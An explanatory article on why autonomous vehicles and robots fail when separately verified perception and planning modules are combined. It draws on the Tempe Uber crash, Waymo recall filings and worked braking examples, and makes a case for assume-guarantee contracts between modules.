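# Verifying robots whose perception and planning modules are safe separately but unsafe together

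## How perception and planning modules are built, tested and connected

Self-driving cars, warehouse robots and aircraft that taxi by camera mostly run on software split into modules. The perception module, usually a neural network followed by a tracker, turns sensor data into estimates of where nearby people and vehicles are, how large they are and how fast they move. The planner turns those estimates into a trajectory. In simple systems a controller takes the planner's place. Verification means gathering evidence that a system meets a stated requirement, for example that a robot keeps at least 0.40 m away from any person. Engineers usually gather that evidence one module at a time. A robot can still hit someone after both modules have passed all their tests, because the perception module sometimes produces outputs that engineers never tested the planner on.

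Developers separate perception from planning because a modular system is easier to debug and a team can replace one part without rebuilding the rest, as *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026), a review of driving architectures, points out. *One Stack to Rule them All* (2024) describes a driving system whose designers fixed the entire data flow so that they could exchange everything else. End-to-end driving, a rival design, couples the learned parts around the final driving behaviour. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of that design, traces its origin to the brittle interfaces of modular systems. An interface here is the data that pass from perception to planner, together with their meaning, timing and stated uncertainty.

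### One frame through the pipeline

In Autoware, an open-source driving system, a detector processes each lidar sweep separately and outputs a box around each object it detects, such as a pedestrian at the kerb. Autoware's reference implementation then passes the boxes to a tracker, which matches them with boxes from earlier sweeps to form tracks. A track links the detections of one object over time and gives its speed and direction. A prediction step extends each track into likely future paths. The planner uses these paths to compute a trajectory, which a control layer turns into steering, throttle and brake commands.

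Designers draw the line between modules in different places. Autoware counts prediction as part of perception, others make it a separate module, and one planner in Autoware's documentation skips prediction and uses the tracks directly. Data can also flow backwards. When the detector suddenly outputs nothing, Autoware can fill the gap from existing tracks, so the object list may include objects that no sensor detected in the current frame.

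When the car moves, its next sensor sweep comes from a different place. *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) therefore draws the system as a ring that runs from perception to controller, physical dynamics, sensor, and back to perception. This is a closed loop, meaning that the robot's actions change what its sensors detect next. A recorded drive has no such loop, because the next frame stays the same whatever the planner outputs during the replay.

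### What crosses the interface

The planner receives a small record for each object. Most of the items below come from Autoware's message format; the timestamp and the covariance come from the minimal object record in *A Plausibility-based Fault Detection Method for High-level Fusion Perception Systems* (2020).

| Item | Content |
|---|---|
| Track identity | A label that stays with the object from frame to frame |
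| Existence | The probability that there is an object at all |
| Class | Pedestrian, car and so on, with a confidence |
| Position and orientation | Where the object is and which way it faces |
| Size | Dimensions or an outline |
| Velocity and acceleration | Current motion |
| Predicted paths | Likely positions over the next seconds |
| Uncertainty | A covariance matrix: how large the errors in the state are likely to be, and how they vary together |
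| Timestamp | The moment to which the data refer |

Some systems pass only part of this information. *One Stack to Rule them All* represents an obstacle by its position, extent, class and predicted positions.

Modules that share a message format may still interpret its values differently. In the documentation of ROS (the Robot Operating System, a framework through which many robots' modules exchange messages), one object message always includes velocity and acceleration fields, but a comment notes that they are valid only for objects that a tracker has followed over several frames. If an object has only just appeared, the velocity that a planner reads is meaningless. Another ROS message has a flag for boxes whose orientation may be reversed, so a car may be facing the opposite way. In *Resolve "Clarify meaning of pose in ObjectKinematics messages"*, Autoware's developers replaced most uses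 of a pose field with the position of the object's centroid because the field's meaning was unclear. According to ROS's *Changelog for package autoware_perception_msgs*, a comment giving the valid range of the class probability (0 to 1) was added only in April 2026.

Autoware offers six types of lidar detector, and users can switch between them by changing one launch argument. Autoware's instructions say that anyone adding their own detector must also set flags that specify whether the tracker should use its estimates of existence probability, size, class and orientation. After a swap, the output has the same format but different errors.

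### How engineers test each module

Perception tests run frame by frame against labelled data. People mark the true boxes and classes in a large set of recordings, the module processes each frame, and a program compares the two. The counts go into a confusion matrix, whose entry in row *i* and column *j* is the number of objects of true class *j* that the module reported as class *i*. *Evaluating Perception for System-Level Task Requirements*, a chapter of a Caltech thesis, includes a background class, so that a missed pedestrian counts as a pedestrian reported as nothing. Two ratios summarise the counts for pedestrians:

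- Precision is the share of reported pedestrians who are really there.
- Recall is the share of real pedestrians whom the module reported.

If a test set contains 1,000 pedestrian boxes and the module finds 950 of them but adds 100 false detections, recall is 95% and precision is 950/1,050, about 90%. Testers usually average the position error, which is the distance between reported and labelled centres.

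These figures don't show the order of the errors. The 50 misses might fall on 50 different pedestrians for one frame each, which a tracker can easily bridge, or on one pedestrian for 50 consecutive frames, which is five seconds at ten frames a second. Recall is 95% in both cases. According to the Caltech chapter, such metrics also count all errors alike, although few of them matter equally for safety. Even in the chapter's simple examples, tuning a detector for the highest pedestrian recall does not necessarily make the whole system safer.

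To test a planner, engineers can give it the true object list from a simulator and check whether the resulting trajectory stays far enough from the objects. Formal proofs about planners often assume a true object list too. Some papers state this assumption explicitly. For example, *Limited Visibility and Uncertainty Aware Motion Planning for Automated Driving* (2018) sets the rate of missed detections to zero within a predefined range. A planner's tested input range is the set of inputs, including sequences of inputs over time, on which engineers have tested it or proved it safe.

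Careful teams test the planner with slightly altered object lists, but this helps less than one might hope. *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark for planning in simulated environments, reports a planner that succeeded on 74% of tasks with true lists, 72% when the simulator dropped 20% of objects at random and 64% when it dropped 40%. With a real vision-language model as the perception module, success fell to 62%, which *PRISM* attributes to systematic rather than random errors. There were only 45 tasks, so the 64% and 62% figures differ by about one task, and the real perception module reduced success about as much as randomly dropping 40% of objects.

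Realistic-looking noise can also mislead. *The Decision Value of Perception Compute* (2026) ran published driving planners on 1,440 logged traffic states, using reference tracks and the tracks that low-compute and full versions of a detector would report. The two versions differed in recall by 0.12 on the actual images. An error profile fitted on 46,469 objects from another dataset had predicted a gap of 0.34, and with it a much larger effect on the planners' decisions.

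The perception test ends with one object list and the planner test starts from another, so both can pass without anyone comparing the two lists. The research literature has the same gap. In *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers on control, verification and runtime assurance. Safety was the most common guarantee, but sensing and perception together made up only 8.5% of the assumption labels. They acknowledge that some papers may have included perception in a broader model, but a reader of such a paper still cannot tell what the planner needs from perception.

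### Tests, statistics and proofs

A single failed test run is enough to show that a system can fail. Even a hundred successful runs are evidence about the next run only if they are a fair sample of the conditions the robot will meet.

With a fair sample, test results become statistical evidence. Damera, Matheu and Baras (2026), in *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering*, give the bound for the case in which nothing goes wrong. If a run fails with probability $\varepsilon$, then $N$ independent runs all succeed with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. Failure probabilities for which this value falls below a chosen $\beta$ are implausible, so with confidence $1-\beta$ the true failure probability is at most

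$$1-\beta^{1/N}.$$

Thirty runs without a failure support the claim, at 95% confidence, that at most 9.5% of runs would fail. Lowering this bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs without a failure. The bound applies only to the distribution the runs came from.

A proof covers every behaviour of a mathematical model, including those nobody thought to test. It applies to the real robot only if the assumptions linking the model to the robot and its surroundings hold. If one of them fails, the robot may crash even though the theorem is still true. Perception is hard to verify this way because it is hard to model. A colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels can take $256^{1{,}800{,}000}$ values (Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu, 2018, *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*). Nobody has a formal definition of what a pedestrian looks like in pixels.

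All three kinds of evidence refer to an operational design domain, the conditions (roads, weather, speeds) in which a system is meant to work. This is different from the planner's tested input range, which describes the data the planner receives from perception. Because of perception errors, a robot on a dry road at noon, well inside its operational design domain, can still feed its planner an object list unlike any in the planner's tests.

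### The condition that connects the modules

Engineers can specify each module with a contract, which pairs an assumption $A$ about the module's inputs and surroundings with a guarantee $G$ about its outputs. The module must satisfy $G$ whenever $A$ holds, but need not if $A$ fails. *Stochastic Assume-Guarantee Contracts for Cyber-Physical System Design Under Probabilistic Requirements* (2017) gives a formal definition in which $A$ and $G$ are sets of behaviours over the module's variables.

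Păsăreanu and colleagues use a traffic light as their example. The braking system's contract is that the car stops within three seconds whenever the perception module outputs "red", but the whole car must stop whenever the light *is* red. Getting from the contract to that requirement requires a guarantee about the perception module that relates the true state of the world to the reported one. Mitra and colleagues stress that such a guarantee is therefore not a property of the network's inputs and outputs alone. Whether a real module satisfies the guarantee is called conformance, which engineers mostly measure on data rather than prove.

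Separate evidence about the two modules adds up only if, whenever perception's own assumption holds,

$$G_{\text{perception}} \Rightarrow A_{\text{planner}}.$$

The planner's assumption must allow for everything that perception's guarantee permits. This also applies to guarantees stated as rates. In a crosswalk example in *Pacti* (2023), a paper on software for calculating with contracts, the car's safety depends on how often perception recognises what is on the crossing, so a controller that requires 95% recognition does not match a detector guaranteed to achieve only 90%.

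In a simulation by Damera and colleagues, a warehouse robot drives 12 m to a dock while a worker crosses its route, and it must stay at least 0.40 m from the worker. Perception guarantees that its reports are at most 0.40 s old and overstate the clearance by at most 0.30 m. One version of the requirement for the local controller, which acts as the planner here, assumes that reports have no delay or error. Every report that perception's guarantee allows must also satisfy the controller's assumption, but a report that is 0.40 s old and overstates the clearance by 0.30 m does not.

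In 0.40 s, the nearest part of the worker's body can move 0.60 m closer (the study allows for 1.5 m/s) and the robot can advance 0.20 m at its top speed. With the 0.30 m error, the total is 1.10 m, so a collision is possible even when the reported clearance is 0.40 m. The study's formula also includes small tolerances and the 0.05 s until the next control step. By this formula, the robot needs a reported clearance of about 1.64 m at full speed.

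Of 384 candidate controllers, 112 passed module tests with ideal reports, but 88 of those 112 broke the requirement on the whole robot once the neighbouring modules performed at the limits of their contracts. More tests with ideal reports could not have exposed the problem, because two controllers that differ only in how they handle old or wrong reports get identical results in such tests. One of the 88 was then run in the complete simulated robot. The robot kept the required 0.40 m clearance from the worker in all 30 standard runs. In a setting near the contract limits, it broke that clearance in 6 of 22 runs and came within 0.14 m of the worker, although every other module kept its contract. That setting was found by a deliberate search, so 6 in 22 is not an estimate of the failure rate in ordinary work, but it does show that the 30 standard runs had missed a real failure.

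Engineers favor four approaches to verifying the connection between perception and planning, and the survey by Mitra and colleagues includes methods for each. Advocates of contracts want to write down what perception guarantees and what the planner assumes, prove that the two match, and measure whether the real perception module conforms. Advocates of whole-system testing run both modules together, in simulation or on the road, and judge only what the robot does. Risk calculation uses measured perception error rates to compute how often the complete system would violate its safety requirement. Runtime checking adds software that monitors stated conditions while the robot operates and triggers a fallback, such as braking, when one fails.

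## How perception outputs take a planner outside its tested range

Perception can send a planner inputs it was never tested on without malfunctioning. Occasionally a single number lies outside the tested range. More often every number is plausible, but the tests didn't cover some other property of the object lists, such as the order in which they arrived, their age, or the size of their errors. Simulations and a few well-documented incidents with real vehicles illustrate most of these mechanisms. As far as the public records show, nobody had formally verified the perception module or the planner in any of those vehicles, so the incidents are not examples of a failed proof.

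### Values beyond the range

Suppose engineers have tested a planner on pedestrians who move at up to 3 m/s. A woman stands still at the kerb beside a parked bicycle. The detector's box covers only her in one frame, but covers both her and the bicycle in the next, 0.1 s later, so its centre jumps by 0.9 m. A tracker that treats the jump as movement calculates a speed of 9 m/s. If the prediction step extends this speed over two seconds, it puts her 18 m from where she stands, and the planner may treat the lane in front of her as free. In a perception test, the same frame adds one position error of 0.9 m to an average over thousands of boxes. Good trackers smooth out such jumps, but smoothing also delays their response to someone who starts running.

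A simple check on the incoming data can reject a pedestrian speed of 9 m/s, but wrong distances are harder to catch. If a pedestrian is 40 m away and perception reports 48 m, the reported distance is ordinary, but the 8 m error is larger than any in the planner's tests. The planner can't calculate this error because it doesn't have the true distance.

In *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025) injected errors of this kind in a driving simulator. They connected a lidar detector and a basic tracker to two rule-based controllers: an emergency brake that acted when the time to collision (distance divided by closing speed) fell below 1.2 s, and an adaptive cruise control that kept the car at least 1.8 s behind the vehicle ahead. They first ran six traffic scenarios 120 times each without added errors.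 They report no collisions in highway following, stop-and-go traffic, cut-ins or encounters with parked vehicles.

They then repeated the scenarios with the same controllers and settings but altered the detector's output. The study is about deliberate interference with lidar, but the controllers would react the same way to these errors whatever their cause, because the errors enter at the detector's output.

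When the reported distances were 20% too long, braking on the highway started 0.5 s late on average, and the time to collision fell below 1.0 s in 18.7% of runs. Distances that were too short led to 46.2% more emergency braking in stop-and-go traffic.

### Objects that disappear for a moment

When a detector misses an object that already has a track, the tracker can extrapolate the track for a while or delete it. If it deletes the track and the object reappears, the object gets a new identity with no movement history. A time-to-collision rule needs a closing speed, so the controller must wait for more frames before applying the rule again, while the true distance keeps shrinking.

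In one set of highway runs, Ganiuly and colleagues removed the vehicle ahead from the detector's output for more than 0.4 s. The car hit that vehicle in 27.3% of these runs. The collisions happened after the vehicle reappeared, because the controller treated it as a new object and restarted its hazard estimate. Braking started an average of 0.6 s later than in the runs without errors. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the 1.2 s rule triggers at 12 m, so a 0.6 s delay uses up half the remaining distance. Stop-and-go traffic produced fewer collisions, but the car came within 1.0 m of another vehicle in 34.6% of runs, compared with 2.3% without errors. A fallback that reduced speed whenever detections became unstable cut the highway collision rate to 9.4% and made journeys 6.8% longer.

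The mechanism in this study is more convincing than its percentages. The study is a preprint and doesn't state how many runs the 27.3% is based on. (It can't be 120, because no whole number of collisions in 120 runs gives that figure.) It also reports emergency braking in 6.1% of the baseline runs, which is odd because braking required a time to collision below 1.2 s and the lowest in any of those runs was 1.6 s. The controllers' own estimates may have been lower than the true values, but the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. The controllers and the tracker were also simple by design. Autoware, which can fill a gap from existing tracks, might handle a 0.4 s gap without trouble. How often gaps last that long on the road depends on whether one missed frame makes the next miss more likely.

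A vehicle's own motion can also cause the gap. Caltech entered a driverless vehicle called Alice in the 2007 Urban Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA. *A Compositional Approach to Diagnosing Faults in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Graebener, Incer and Murray, 2025) describes a failure based loosely on the team's experience with Alice. The vehicle approached an intersection where other cars were already waiting, detected them, and braked to let them go first. Braking pitched the vehicle forward and tilted its lidars towards the ground, so the waiting cars dropped out of the data. Once Alice had stopped, the lidars levelled out and detected the cars again. The software treated them as new arrivals that had to wait for Alice, so Alice drove into the intersection.

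Graebener and colleagues model the planner as a set of rules about Alice's place in the queue. Whenever a car disappears from perception's output, Alice moves up one place, which is correct if the car has driven off. If three cars disappear at once, Alice moves from fourth place to first. Another rule keeps Alice in first place until it has taken its turn, even if the cars reappear. The planner in this model follows all of its rules, and its only written assumption, that Alice holds exactly one place in the queue, stays true throughout.

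The gap appears only when the planner's own braking command moves the sensors, so testing for it requires a closed loop. A perception test on recordings from a level vehicle would not reveal it, nor would a planner test that uses the true list of cars.

A Waymo robotaxi had a related failure on a public road in 2026. It was following the directions of an officer controlling traffic when something briefly blocked its view of the officer, and it then had a collision, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, an enthusiast site's paraphrase of the recall filing, adds that the car had stopped as directed and moved off when passing traffic hid the officer and the intersection looked clear. An order to stop still applies while the officer is out of sight, but a planner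 that uses only what is currently visible loses it. The recall covered all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles, as Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November.

### Changing labels that reset a track

An object can also lose its history even when the detector finds it in every frame. The class the detector assigns may change from one frame to the next. If the tracker matches only boxes of the same class, this change ends the old track and starts a new one with an age of zero.

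Consider a car travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) when its detector first picks up a pedestrian 40 m ahead. The brakes respond 0.3 s after the planner's command and then slow the car at 6 m/s². To stop, the car needs

$$15 \times 0.3 + \frac{15^2}{2 \times 6} = 4.5 + 18.75 = 23.25\ \text{m}.$$

The planner ignores any track younger than 0.5 s, because a new track's speed estimate is unreliable and the object may not exist. If the label stays the same, the car covers 7.5 m while the planner waits. That leaves 32.5 m, so the car stops 9.25 m before the pedestrian.

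Now suppose the label changes from pedestrian to cyclist after 0.4 s and back to pedestrian after 0.8 s. Each change resets the track, which doesn't reach an age of 0.5 s until 1.3 s after the first detection. By then the car has covered 19.5 m and only 20.5 m remain. It travels another 4.5 m before the brakes respond, brakes over the last 16 m, and hits the pedestrian at

$$\sqrt{15^2 - 2 \times 6 \times 16} = \sqrt{33} \approx 5.7\ \text{m/s},$$

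or about 21 km/h.

Every frame contained a detection in the right place, so a perception test that ignores class would give this sequence 100% recall. At ten frames a second, a test that also checks class would find four wrong labels, which would barely change a score computed over thousands of frames.

Testing the planner with a single label change may not expose the problem either. The car can cover 16.75 m before it needs the remaining 23.25 m to stop, so the planner must command braking within 1.12 s. A single label change before braking starts must happen before 0.5 s, and the new track is then old enough before 1.0 s. If the planner keeps braking once it has started, the car therefore stops in time whenever the change happens. A collision requires at least two label changes, with the last reset later than about 0.62 s. A contract could rule this out, for instance by requiring a track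 to keep its age when its label changes.

### The Tempe crash

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving software hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash, and its *Vehicle Automation Report* gives the following sequence of events.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
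|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the SUV |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Several switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left of the SUV |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Stationary, partly in the SUV's path |
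| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane, fully in its path |

The software normally predicted an object's path from its label and its earlier positions, but it stopped using the earlier positions whenever the label changed. It assumed that vehicles and bicycles in a lane would travel along that lane, and it treated objects labelled "other" as stationary. The woman was walking across the lanes, and none of these predictions included sideways movement. Because her label changed repeatedly, the software kept discarding the earlier positions that showed her path across the road.

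Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and let it increase by no more than 5 m/s² each second. Under these limits, the SUV would need about 42 m to stop from 45 mph. The recorded speeds imply that the SUV was about 110 m from the point of impact when radar first detected the woman. It was about 22 m away when the software first predicted she would be fully in its path.

At 1.5 s before impact, the software planned to steer around the woman to the right. By 1.2 s, this was no longer possible, and the software registered an emergency. It then held back braking for one second, a step Uber called action suppression, so that the software could check the hazard or the human operator could take over. After that second, the permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision. The design did not allow maximum braking just to soften the impact when a collision could not be prevented, so the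 software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator took the wheel 0.02 s before the SUV hit the woman at 39 mph.

The software reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. The SUV was inside its operational design domain, on a mapped route and a dry road with street lighting, at a speed within its operating limits. Its perception module still produced a sequence of outputs that its prediction and braking rules could not handle.

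The changing labels were one cause of the collision, but officially not the main one. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* gives the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone distracted her. It also cites Uber's inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks and its weak supervision of operators, among other factors.

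After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's previous positions when its label changed. Uber then ran a simulation, feeding the recorded sensor data through a September 2018 version of the software. According to Uber, this version would have labelled the woman a pedestrian at about 88 m, predicted that she was crossing, and started braking more than 4 s before the original moment of impact. The new version also contained other changes, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of keeping the earlier positions.

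### False objects and the cost of waiting

Uber had introduced action suppression because its software sometimes detected emergencies that did not exist. A false object enters the planner's data in the same format as a real one. If it appears in the car's path, the planner brakes or swerves unnecessarily, and a vehicle behind may hit the car. Planner tests that use the true object list contain no false objects.

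When Ganiuly and colleagues inserted a false obstacle on the highway, it triggered emergency braking in 41.8% of runs. In nearly three quarters of those cases, the obstacle existed for less than 0.3 s. The time gap between vehicles fell below 1.2 s after the false braking in 38.7% of the affected runs. Requiring an obstacle to appear in three consecutive frames reduced false emergency braking by 63.7%.

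Such a rule also delays the response to real objects. The planner in the braking example waits 0.5 s for the same reason, while the vehicle travels 7.5 m, and it waits again whenever the track resets. In Tempe, the car covered about 19 of the last 22 m during the one-second pause. A waiting period that suits a detector with many false alarms may be dangerous with a detector whose labels keep changing. The planner's engineers can't choose a suitable waiting period unless they know the order and duration of perception's errors.

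Uber removed action suppression after the crash and told the NTSB that false alarms had not increased. By then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, so this is weak evidence that false alarms would not increase on a road with a 45 mph limit.

### Objects that fit no class

A detector assigns classes from a fixed list. If an object isn't on the list, the detector may assign it the most similar class, put it in a catch-all category, or output nothing. The planner then responds according to rules that engineers wrote for other objects.

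Uber's software labelled objects as vehicles, pedestrians or bicyclists, and labelled anything unknown "other". It treated an "other" object as a possible obstacle only if the object was directly in the SUV's path. That is reasonable for a bin at the roadside, but dangerous if the object is a person about to step into the lane.

Even the correct label would have solved only part of the problem. The NTSB concluded that the software's design made no allowance for people who cross the road away from a crosswalk. The software assigned these pedestrians no goal, and it could predict their path from their observed speed only while it continuously labelled them as pedestrians.

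Ordinary perception tests can miss such objects because the people who label the test data often use the same list of classes. If the list has no entry for an overturned trailer, they may leave the trailer out or label it as something else, and the recall figures for cars and pedestrians stay the same.

Some hazards, such as a flooded or closed lane, are not objects in this sense because they have no class, heading or velocity. A planner that receives only a list of boxes will treat a flooded road as empty unless perception passes on information about the water in another form and the planner has a rule for it.

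### Late data

A delay of 0.40 s could reduce the simulated warehouse robot's clearance by 0.80 m. Distances shrink faster on the road. If two cars drive toward each other at 15 m/s each, the gap between them shrinks by 6 m in 0.2 s.

The planner can use a timestamp to extrapolate each object's position to the present. This works for a car at constant speed but not for a pedestrian who stepped off the kerb after the measurement. Irregular delays also distort speed estimates. If a tracker assumes that frames are 0.1 s apart and one arrives after 0.2 s, it calculates twice the true speed for that step.

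A perception module can score well on recorded data no matter how slowly it runs, because the recorded scene does not change while the module processes it. On a busy on-board computer, the module may take longer in the scenes with the most objects.

### Uncertainty that gets lost at the interface

Suppose the tracker's best estimate puts a pedestrian 2.5 m to the side of the car's planned path. If the error has a standard deviation of 0.2 m, she is almost certainly clear of the path. If the standard deviation is 1.5 m and the errors follow a normal distribution, there is a 15% chance that she is within 1 m of the path. If the tracker sends only its best estimate, the planner receives the same message in both cases and plans the same trajectory.

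When the lidar first detected the woman in Tempe, 5.2 s before impact, the software had no history from which to determine her speed, and it predicted that she would stay where she was. The rest of the software then treated an object of unknown speed as stationary.

Reporting perception's uncertainty helps only if the planner uses it. In the simulations by Ganiuly and colleagues, every bounding box came with a confidence score, but the controllers' rules used only distance and relative speed, so a doubtful detection had the same effect as a certain one. If perception understates the uncertainty, a planner that uses it will still keep too little distance.

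### Ordinary values in an untested order or combination

A planner may pass tests with a vehicle ahead and tests with an empty road but still fail when the perception output alternates between the two. It brakes when the vehicle is in the list of detected objects, releases the brakes or accelerates when the vehicle is missing from the next frame, and brakes again when the vehicle reappears one frame later.

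Ganiuly and colleagues produced this pattern by making detections alternate between consecutive frames. The car switched repeatedly between braking and accelerating in 52.4% of runs and 61.2% of cut-in runs. Limiting how fast the braking command could change stopped the oscillation in 78.5% of the affected runs.

That remedy can delay full braking in an emergency. Under the limit Uber used in Tempe, the SUV would have needed 1.4 s to reach its full permitted braking. Uber later quadrupled the limit.

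Engineers can't test every sequence. If one object can only be present or absent, 20 frames (two seconds at ten frames a second) allow more than a million sequences. If it can also have any of four labels when it is present, there are about 95 trillion. Most of these will never occur. To choose which to test, the planner's engineers need to know which sequences their perception module produces.

Errors of different kinds can also add up. The braking example shows this if the object lists reach the planner 0.3 s late.

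| Label | Delay of the data | Braking command | Distance left | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | None | After 0.5 s | 32.5 m | Stops with 9.25 m to spare |
| Stable | 0.3 s | After 0.8 s | 28.0 m | Stops with 4.75 m to spare |
| One change at 0.4 s | None | After 0.9 s | 26.5 m | Stops with 3.25 m to spare |
| One change at 0.4 s | 0.3 s | After 1.2 s | 22.0 m | Hits the pedestrian at 3.9 m/s |

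A team that tests delays and label changes separately would pass this planner on both. Each uses up part of the same 9.25 m margin, and together they exceed it.

### What Waymo's recall filings reveal

The Tempe crash is unusual because investigators published the perception module's output almost frame by frame. For later incidents, the main public records are often the recall notices companies submit to the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Two of Waymo's notices from 2026 describe failures somewhere between detecting a hazard and responding to it.

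On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi reached a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. Floodwater from a creek in San Antonio, Texas, swept the car away, and crews recovered it four days later, according to WPXI's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026). The incident led Waymo to recall 3,791 vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo submitted on 6 May, states that the vehicles "may slow but not stop" when they detect a flooded lane that might be too deep to cross on faster roads.

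The notice doesn't establish whether perception worked and the planner failed. Perception may have reported the water with low confidence, for which slowing down was the intended response, or it may have underestimated the depth. Alternatively, the planner may have had no rule for stopping on a fast road, where a stationary car is a hazard. Waymo's first remedy doesn't help to decide between these explanations, because it only kept the cars away from roads at risk of flooding. Waymo narrowed the operational design domain with weather restrictions and map changes while it worked on a permanent fix.

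The second notice, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), covers 3,871 vehicles that could enter freeway construction zones at speed. It lists 13 events. In six, in Phoenix in April, cars drove past ramp closure signs that they did not recognise. In the other seven, all in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, cars drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo gave two possible reasons for the May events: the software had put too much weight on avoiding other hazards "and/or" had failed to recognise the construction zone. The first would be a planning error and the second a perception error.

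Waymo changed both perception and planning. The new software recognised construction zones better, gave them higher priority than other freeway hazards, and slowed the car when it might be in one. All of Waymo's driverless vehicles had the update by 29 June, but the problem continued. In November, California barred Waymo from the state's freeways after a series of incidents in construction zones, and Waymo filed a further recall over closed freeway lanes, The Straits Times reported.

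NHTSA's form has a field for the cause of the defect, which Waymo left empty in both notices. Each notice names the whole automated driving system as the affected component. An earlier notice, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, is a little more specific. It describes a car that slowed to 5 mph for a school bus in September 2025 and drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm, and it limits the defect to software releases from 20 August 2025 until the release of 5 November. But a release can change both perception and planning. Recall filings rarely identify the module at fault, so nobody can use them to count how often perception has taken a planner outside its tested range.

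## The case for contracts between modules

If each module had a contract, an investigator could say which one failed when Waymo's robotaxi drove into floodwater. Suppose perception's contract allowed it to misjudge water depth by at most 5 cm. If the car's log showed an estimate 30 cm too shallow, perception broke its guarantee. If the estimate was accurate and the car drove on anyway, either the planner broke its own guarantee or the contract was wrong.

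Engineers who favour contracts want to establish, before the robot drives, that its modules are safe together. They write down what perception must deliver, prove that the rest of the system is safe as long as perception delivers it, and then check the perception module against the same statement. Planners, brakes and vehicle motion follow code and equations, for which proof tools are well established. Camera images are much harder to model, so the proof uses the written statement in place of the camera and the neural network.

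### The assume-guarantee rule

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, divide a robot into two parts. $M_1$ is the controller together with the vehicle's dynamics, meaning the way the vehicle moves in response to commands. $M_2$ is the sensor together with the perception module. They write $\langle A, M, P\rangle$ for the claim that any system containing $M$ has property $P$ whenever the system satisfies assumption $A$. The rule is then

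$$\frac{\langle A, M_1, P\rangle \qquad \langle \text{true}, M_2, A\rangle}{\langle \text{true}, M_1 \parallel M_2, P\rangle}$$

The claims above the line are the premises, and the claim below it is the conclusion. "True" means "no assumption", and $M_1 \parallel M_2$ means $M_1$ and $M_2$ running together. In words, if $M_1$ satisfies $P$ under assumption $A$, and $M_2$ satisfies $A$, then $M_1$ and $M_2$ together satisfy $P$.

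The same $A$ serves as the planner's assumption and as perception's guarantee, and engineers can establish the two premises separately and by different methods.

### The braking example, repaired

In the braking example, the car travels at 15 m/s, its detector picks up a pedestrian 40 m ahead, and its planner ignores any track younger than 0.5 s. Property $P$ is that the car stops before it reaches the pedestrian, and $M_1$ consists of the planner, the brakes and the moving car.

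The car needs 23.25 m to stop, so the planner must command braking within 1.117 s of the first detection. The assumption $A$ is therefore that the last track reset before braking comes no later than 0.617 s after that detection.

The first premise is now easy to prove. In any history of labels and detections that satisfies $A$, the track reaches an age of 0.5 s within 1.117 s, the planner commands braking with at least 23.25 m left, and the car stops, provided the planner keeps braking once it has started. The proof doesn't require reasoning about images or neural networks.

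The second premise fails because the label change at 0.8 s resets the track 0.18 s too late. An engineer can find this fault by checking a log of the perception module's tracks against $A$, without running the planner or simulating the road.

One repair is to let a track keep its age when its label changes. The car then stops as early as it would with a stable label. The tracker is ordinary code, so engineers can prove that a label change never resets a track. Missed detections can still end a track, and engineers have to measure on data how often the network misses the same pedestrian for several frames in a row.

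A fuller contract also covers late data and shorter detection ranges. If perception first detects the pedestrian at a distance of $r$ metres and its object lists reach the planner $t_{\text{delay}}$ seconds late, the car stops in time when

$$t_{\text{reset}} + t_{\text{delay}} \le \frac{r - 23.25}{15} - 0.5.$$

For $r = 40$ the right-hand side is 0.617 s. A reset at 0.4 s and a delay of 0.3 s each satisfy the condition alone but violate it together. If the first detection comes at 35 m, only 0.28 s is left for resets and delay combined. Below 30.75 m the right-hand side is negative, so no perception module can satisfy the contract, however accurate it is. The engineers would then have to shorten the planner's waiting period or slow the car down.

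### Generating the assumption automatically

Arithmetic by hand was enough to derive the assumption for one pedestrian and one braking rule. Păsăreanu and colleagues use an algorithm instead, and they tried it on an experimental system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway by camera. Its perception module, TaxiNet, is a 24-layer neural network that takes a picture of the taxiway and outputs the aircraft's distance from the centre line in metres and the angle between its heading and the centre line in degrees. A controller uses these outputs to turn the aircraft left, turn it right or keep it going straight. The aircraft must stay within 8 m of the centre line and point no more than 35° away from it.

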